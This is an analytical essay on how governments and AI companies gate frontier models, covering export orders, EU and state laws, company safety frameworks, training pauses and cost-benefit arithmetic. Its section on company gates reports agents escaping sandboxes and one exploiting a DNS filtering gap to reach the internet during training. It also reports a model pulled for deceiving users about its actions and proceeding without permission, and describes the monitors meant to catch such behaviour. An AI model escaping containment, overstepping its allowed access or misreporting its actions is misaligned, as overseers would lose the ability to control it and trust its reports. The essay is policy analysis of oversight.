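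The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditor may well find serious faults, but no official has to read the report before the company trains or releases its next model.

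### Binding duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union has the strongest binding law of the three, but it has no approval gate for frontier models either. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

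A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and may not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model, or slightly later in some cases. The AI Office can question the report, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

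The Commission acts afterward. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Before requiring any of those last three measures, it may open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is one way to close an objection, and the procedure is written down before any dispute begins. A developer that ignores a demand risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

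California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in court, but the act doesn't let any state official block a model's release.

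In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

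| Measure | Must an official approve first? | Written objection? | Grounds known beforehand? | Clear way to close it? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over Mythos, April | In effect, for new partners | None published | No | No | None |
| Federal review, June order and August framework | No, officially | Not required by the order | Only to companies shown the framework, if at all | None published | None in the order |
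| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, June | Yes, once the letter arrived | Yes, but without the real concern | No | No | Only in court, on narrow grounds |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors report to the company | Standards still to come | The company decides | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if the Commission acts | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, through binding commitments | EU courts |
| California SB 53 | No | A lawsuit after a violation | Yes | Comply and pay any penalty | State courts |
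| New York RAISE Act | No | A penalty action after a violation | Yes | Comply and pay any penalty | State courts |

### Urgent security measure or arbitrary licensing

The administration's best argument is that it needed to act quickly. Fable was already available to the public, Mythos had shown how many flaws such a model can find, and rulemaking could have taken months. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He was responding to a claim that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by complaining to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). The Amazon report was also new evidence, so the government could reasonably re-examine a model its testers had already seen.

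Transformer agreed that some models probably need government oversight but called this version arbitrary because it came after release and had no agreed tests or thresholds. Kessler's testimony supports much of that criticism. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review. The stated reason also changed from military intelligence to a jailbreak, then to the state of the government's own defenses, and finally to diversion, which leaves a company unable to know which reason to answer.

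Some critics suspect that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the two fell out over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

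The government's treatment of OpenAI weakens this suspicion but does not remove it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI released it on those terms on 26 June. The company said such reviews were not sustainable. Anthropic was therefore not the only target, but it was the only company that received an order and lost a model already on sale.

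The legal basis is doubtful too. Fable users send questions and receive answers, but never obtain the model's weights or code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to call such an exchange an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The department could respond that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a danger Anthropic has warned about.

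Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted export control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company losing customers every day has little reason to wait for a ruling.

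Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary review. That makes it hard for any developer with a model like Fable to refuse the review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that, without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use against a dangerous model. Congress could preserve the government's ability to act within hours and still require it to state the danger and the remedy in the same letter.

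## The gates AI companies set for themselves

The US government held back Anthropic's models twice in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or stopped their own work more often than that, without being legally required to. Both companies have published safety frameworks with internal gates that a model has to pass.

A gate that an AI company sets for itself usually has four parts. The company picks a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It then specifies which safeguards a model needs beyond that threshold. Staff test the model and review the safeguards, and a named executive or committee decides whether the work goes on, so the company is reviewing its own work.

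### Who can stop a training run

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which scored a model's risk with safeguards in place. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below and keep developing only those at "high" or below, and its board had a veto.

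Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, leaves it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, to decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may continue. They can therefore stop a training run. Outside reviewers can only comment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway.

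Under the policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and it must match their precautions before continuing. In a close race against competitors with weak or unknown precautions, Anthropic may proceed, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

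The published analysis can also come after a model is in use. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, not with each model. If it decides that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

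When OpenAI's monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts on-call staff from the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework describes no similar review that a training run must pass.

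### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's judgments "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see them all.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. The company relies on containment because it cannot yet rely on alignment, meaning how dependably a model does what its developers intend. Models have no live internet access during frontier training, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the sandbox. Research also includes unusually large experiments, such as one in which 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem.

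The danger changes most when OpenAI's staff start using a model. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Before staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitoring software can detect its intentions. Some tests check how the new model behaves when records of real programming work are replayed. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

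In the fall of 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman called the decision normal because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back an unreliable product, so this case is weak evidence of how it would treat a dangerous model that customers liked.

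Safety cases are a recent addition. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines ask developers to check training tasks for ways to cheat, keep records that an agent cannot alter, and track whether a model recognizes tests, stopping training if set limits are exceeded. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff use or release.

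### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

OpenAI paused some research after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which began when models escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August it was also holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment.

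The September incident began with an ordinary search exercise. An agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

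Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear a top-priority alarm. If this alarm had that priority, they missed the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training*, the safety case had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. Monitoring did notice, but the model had reached the internet even though OpenAI had strengthened its defenses after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also reports this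 failure.

Before resuming, the company required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to complete further attacks on its own defenses. It added blocking at two independent layers and restarted on 1 October. It decided not to train the model involved further.

This is close to a well-written formal objection, because it identifies the claim that failed and the evidence needed to restore it. The second condition is weaker, since OpenAI did not say how many attacks the defenses had to survive. The company also decided for itself that it had met both conditions.

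OpenAI now has a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if Control Room fails, which is a safer default than letting work continue. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to give the order, so in September a faster switch would have helped only if they had decided to use it sooner.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

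In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Amodei still announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no incident prompted the delay. The aim was to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights.

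Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had also begun requiring its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. Smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. During those 14 days, staff may use the model for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use.

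| Step | What has to happen before work continues | How precise the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, summer | Stronger research defenses and wider monitoring | Names the work, but gives no pass mark |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run, August | More evidence of alignment | Does not say how much |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Proof that the gap is closed, and more attack tests | Clear on the gap, vague on the tests |
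| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Enough progress on security and alignment | The company decides what is enough |
| Anthropic's pause on general release, November | Better classifiers against misuse | Names the safeguard, but not the level it must reach |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nothing | Ends on a fixed day |

Only the September pause came with a fault that an outsider could have checked. In January Anthropic could have a sound reason to begin training or to wait longer, but outsiders would have no published standard for judging it.

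Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that outsiders never saw the original start date and may not see the real one. It also cites Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, which warned investors that the company had put off pretraining for "more than a month" to guard against theft. It concludes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The 14-day wait has no such backing, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

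### Thresholds that moved

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets rules for protecting models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to protect against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

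The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is serious, but a thief could also post the weights online, where anyone could remove the safeguards. An outside reviewer might still have accepted the change, but the company did not need outside approval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after it had put the required safeguards in place and assessed the model again. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

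Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research may also be close now. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

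Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year covers only well-specified tasks.

That estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the line, which concerns overall capabilities and a continuing acceleration. But AI was already helping with research a year ago, so a comparison with progress before AI contributed significantly could show a larger increase. Crossing the line triggers the policy's two conditional promises to delay and requires an outside review of any risk report from which Anthropic has cut important information.

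OpenAI's record is more mixed. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations instead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached the thresholds.

OpenAI applied the old text before the new one was ready. After early signs that its model Astra might be "Critical" at hacking, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave another model with the same rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted security customers. The "Critical" rating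 therefore led to tighter conditions, but OpenAI still released the model outside the company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI defended dismissing three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the week before. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

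The three dispute this. In an open letter to board members and the company's safety bodies, they asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion. They warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking up. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job.

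OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the case shows a weakness in company gates. The employer decides when a conversation with an outside evaluator becomes a breach, and an employee who misjudges that can lose their job. A law could instead name a regulator that staff may always report to, as the lessons of the 737 MAX suggest.

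Anthropic has more detailed written protections. Staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose between recipients, and the policy forbids retaliation. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But in July the company stopped promising to show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, and gave secrecy and the company's growth as reasons for the change. As a result, fewer people will be able to notice if the public version omits something important.

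Outside evaluators could give an objector another channel. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

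### Fast, well informed and self-judged

A regulator would have struggled to match OpenAI's speed in September. The company found the fault in minutes, stopped the run the same day and finished its repairs in less than two weeks. It could act this quickly partly because its monitoring inspects a model's internal activity at every word fragment the model writes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. A regulator could demand the records but would still depend on the company's engineers to explain them.

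Companies can also change a bad rule quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature methods could take decades, so developers should adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them. He would judge a framework by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open. Anthropic does well on frequency of revision, with five versions between February and July 2026 and a public list of changes.

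How often a company revises its safety policy doesn't show whether it is learning or weakening its commitments. The timing and direction of a change are better evidence. A company should need someone else's agreement before it loosens a requirement that its next model has to meet within days. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish them on the day they take effect.

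The companies have made real sacrifices. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. But competition makes it harder to stop just when several companies are close to the same dangerous ability. Anthropic designed its policy around that problem and concludes in it that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

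The arguments on both sides support having different people decide when to stop a training run and when to restart it. Anyone responsible for monitoring a run should be able to stop it at once, and those people will nearly always work for the developer. Restarting is less urgent, and the company has the most to gain from it. In September, an outside evaluator could have tested the repaired network filter and attacked the new defenses before OpenAI resumed training. METR is now examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it will have much of the access needed to decide on a restart, but it has no power to keep the run on hold.

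## What gates cost and when they are worth it

An approval gate imposes five kinds of burden. The applicant has to produce evidence and usually has to pay the regulator to review it. Delay reduces the developer's revenue and makes customers wait for the product. Reviewers will hold some sound projects by mistake, and some firms will never apply because they expect these burdens. Nobody can count the products those firms would have made, so the published figures mostly cover evidence, fees and delay.

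### Fees are the small part

A company that applies to sell a new drug in fiscal 2027 pays $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half as much if it doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. FDA also charges an annual program fee of $416,857. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue from these fees at about $1.5 billion for the year.

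The trials cost far more than the fee. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median pivotal trial, the kind used to decide whether a drug works, cost $19 million, and the 59 drugs they studied averaged more than two such trials each. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues put the median cost of bringing a drug to market at $985 million, counting failed candidates and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The fee is less than half a percent of that. But a careful company would run some of the trials even without a regulator, so the gate accounts for only part of the total.

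Delays also cost money. Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2024 that each day of delay costs a typical drug about $500,000 in sales, so the application fee equals about nine days of lost sales. The FDA has proposed halving the fee for drugs whose early trials take place in the United States. BioSpace's opinion article *For PDUFA VIII, the most valuable incentive may be time* responds that small biotechnology firms would rather have speed. The Tufts estimate supports this, since the $2.3 million discount equals less than five days of sales.

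Nuclear reviews have similar proportions. NuScale Power says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing its application for a small reactor. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office put the NRC's fees for certifying a design at $50 million to $75 million. The NRC accepted NuScale's application in March 2017, finished the technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a more powerful version and had to apply again. The second review took less than two years.

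British regulators also charge vendors for their time. In 2021 Rolls-Royce SMR raised £405 million, more than half of it from the government, to develop a small reactor and take it into the Generic Design Assessment. Much of that money pays for engineering that any buyer would want, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of the assessment alone. Hitachi's reactor spent more than four years in the process and won acceptance in December 2017. Thirteen months later Hitachi suspended its Welsh project over financing, and nobody has used the approval.

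### Fifty years of argument about drug delay

In 1973, Sam Peltzman published the first major attempt to measure whether the FDA's gate was worth its cost. He studied the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug works. Using data from before 1962, he fitted a formula that predicted the number of new drugs from market size, then applied it to later years. New drugs fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–71, and the formula predicted almost none of the drop.

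Peltzman also looked for evidence that the 1962 law had helped patients by keeping useless drugs off the market. If such drugs had been common before the law, doctors would have tried them and given up on them, so sales of new drugs should have faded faster before the law than after it. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the law's net effect on patients was as harmful as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

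One reply was that the number of new drugs had started to fall around 1960, before the law, perhaps because chemists had used up the easier discoveries. FDA officials argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations and that important advances had held steady. In 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins criticized Peltzman's measure of the benefit, which works only if doctors can tell from experience that a drug is useless. The case for controlled trials is that doctors often can't tell this from experience.

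Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of the shortage of discoveries by comparing the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded in 1978 that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. This is better evidence than Peltzman's because both countries had the same science to draw on, but it measures only what the gate cost, not the harm it prevented.

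The user fees that began in 1992 sped up reviews, which allowed a different test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wrote in its letter *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that about 70 percent of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States, whereas 70 percent won it abroad in 1992. High prices in the United States also give companies a reason to launch there first.

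Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at 56,000 years, an extreme upper limit. But the same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

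The most useful result for AI may be a 2019 finding by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat that the FDA's standard for drug trials is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. The agency usually accepts about a 2.5 percent chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. After weighing the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, they calculated that it should accept a chance of more than 20 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and less than 2 percent for prostate cancer.

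None of these studies can show how often a gate prevents a rare disaster like thalidomide, which would hardly have shown up in an average year's sales.

### What a hold would cost an AI developer

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Automated testing costs far less. In 2025 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues put nine models through nine tests of AI agents, with more than 21,000 runs, for about $40,000.

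Skilled people cost more. The objection about Heron's safeguards required 3,000 attempts, each from a different script. If a script takes a tester four hours at $200 an hour, the test would cost $2.4 million, and twenty such tests would cost $48 million. The regulator's share would be smaller. An agency with a budget of $100 million a year and 20 models to review would spend $5 million on each, close to the FDA's application fee.

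The revenue at stake is much larger. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about $1.3 billion a week and $184 million a day. A hold on a new model would put only part of that at risk, because customers could keep using the old ones. Quarterly growth gives a rough ceiling on the amount at risk. Revenue averaged $57 million a day more in the third quarter than in the second, and new models can't account for all of the increase.

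Idle computers are the other expense. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $19 billion, or $69 million a day. A hold that idled 30 percent of its computers would waste about $20 million a day, but the company could switch most of them to serving customers or to smaller experiments.

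Anthropic could not easily afford a long hold. It has committed to pay about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and Understanding AI calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. The company has also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

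Lost revenue can overstate what society loses, because some of it goes to rivals that serve their customers nearly as well, or understate it, because a useful model is worth more to its users than they pay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down but also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If his prediction is even partly right, some delays would lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented.

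### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). When forecasters at the AI Futures Project added the delay to their model of AI progress, the predicted arrival of dangerous capabilities moved back by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

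The gap is so wide because only the training run was postponed. Anthropic's researchers kept running experiments, improving algorithms and using existing models to help with both. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 13 percent in six weeks, so the postponed run starts with better methods and makes up some of the lost time. Developers can also make existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the usual measure of pretraining progress does not depend on reinforcement learning.

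The company loses six weeks of help from the new model. If its researchers now work 1.9 times as fast as they could without AI, and the new model would raise that to 2 times, the same arithmetic as for a waiting period gives a loss of about two days. This simplified example is not the forecasters' own calculation, but its result is about the same size as theirs.

A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect because the losses add up, and they grow as each model contributes more to research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test the waits that Amodei proposed and adopted. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of a company's computing that is used to make AI more capable.

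| Measure | Estimated delay | What arrives later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
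| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from one group's modeling, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland says the waiting periods are highly uncertain and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The ranking is more believable than the numbers because it follows from Larsen and Dean's point that any such proposal slows AI only if it leaves developers with less of something they need, such as computing or labor, or makes them use it less efficiently.

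*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a much larger slowdown. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, so a milestone two years away would be four years away. The paper assumes that better algorithms depend on experiments that need more computing, an assumption it describes as open to dispute.

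Unused progress can also build up during a delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if a rule stops large training runs while algorithms keep improving, a company can catch up very quickly once the rule ends. Someone might also steal the unused discoveries. They still favor such a limit, because even a temporary delay gives people more time.

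Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and a better-guarded model may be worth the wait even if, as the estimate of two to three days implies, the next dangerous capability arrives on almost the same date. The delay also seems to have cost the company little. Its stock-market filing had warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and let rivals gain ground, but Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

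### A break-even example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a gate requires $50 million of evidence and delays a model by 60 days, and each day costs $20 million. The total is

$50 million + (60 × $20 million) = $1.25 billion

If a gate costs $1.25 billion and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion, the gate pays for itself if it cuts the probability of that disaster by more than 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800.

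| Change to the example | Cost of the gate | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 billion | 0.125 points |
| Review takes 10 days | $250 million | 0.025 points |
| Review takes 180 days | $3.65 billion | 0.365 points |
| Each day costs $2 million | $170 million | 0.017 points |
| Each day costs $100 million | $6.05 billion | 0.605 points |
| The disaster costs $100 billion | $1.25 billion | 1.25 points |
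| The disaster costs $16 trillion | $1.25 billion | 0.008 points |
| The disaster costs $1 billion | $1.25 billion | Impossible |

David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. The FRONTIER Act classifies a single incident as catastrophic once its damage reaches $1 billion. A gate this expensive could not pay for itself by preventing one $1 billion incident, even if it always worked.

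For 20 models a year, the gates in the first row would cost $25 billion. To be worth it, they would have to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster about once every 40 years. People who expect AI to cause such a disaster within a decade will find the gates cheap, while those who think it will probably never happen will see them as a large added cost for a useful technology.

Evidence and fees are fairly easy to estimate, and a law can limit the length of a review. The daily cost is much less certain, and the reduction in probability is unknown. It helps to divide that reduction into three parts. Suppose 2 percent of models have a flaw that could cause the disaster, the gate catches 60 percent of those, and a flaw that gets through causes the disaster one time in ten:

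0.02 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points

That is just short of breaking even. A gate that caught 90 percent would reduce the probability by 0.18 points and would be worth using. Nobody has measured any of the three numbers for a frontier model.

A developer that expects a review may fix faults before applying, so a gate can be more valuable than its record of objections suggests. But blocking a model achieves less if another company could cause the same disaster with a model that doesn't have to pass the gate.

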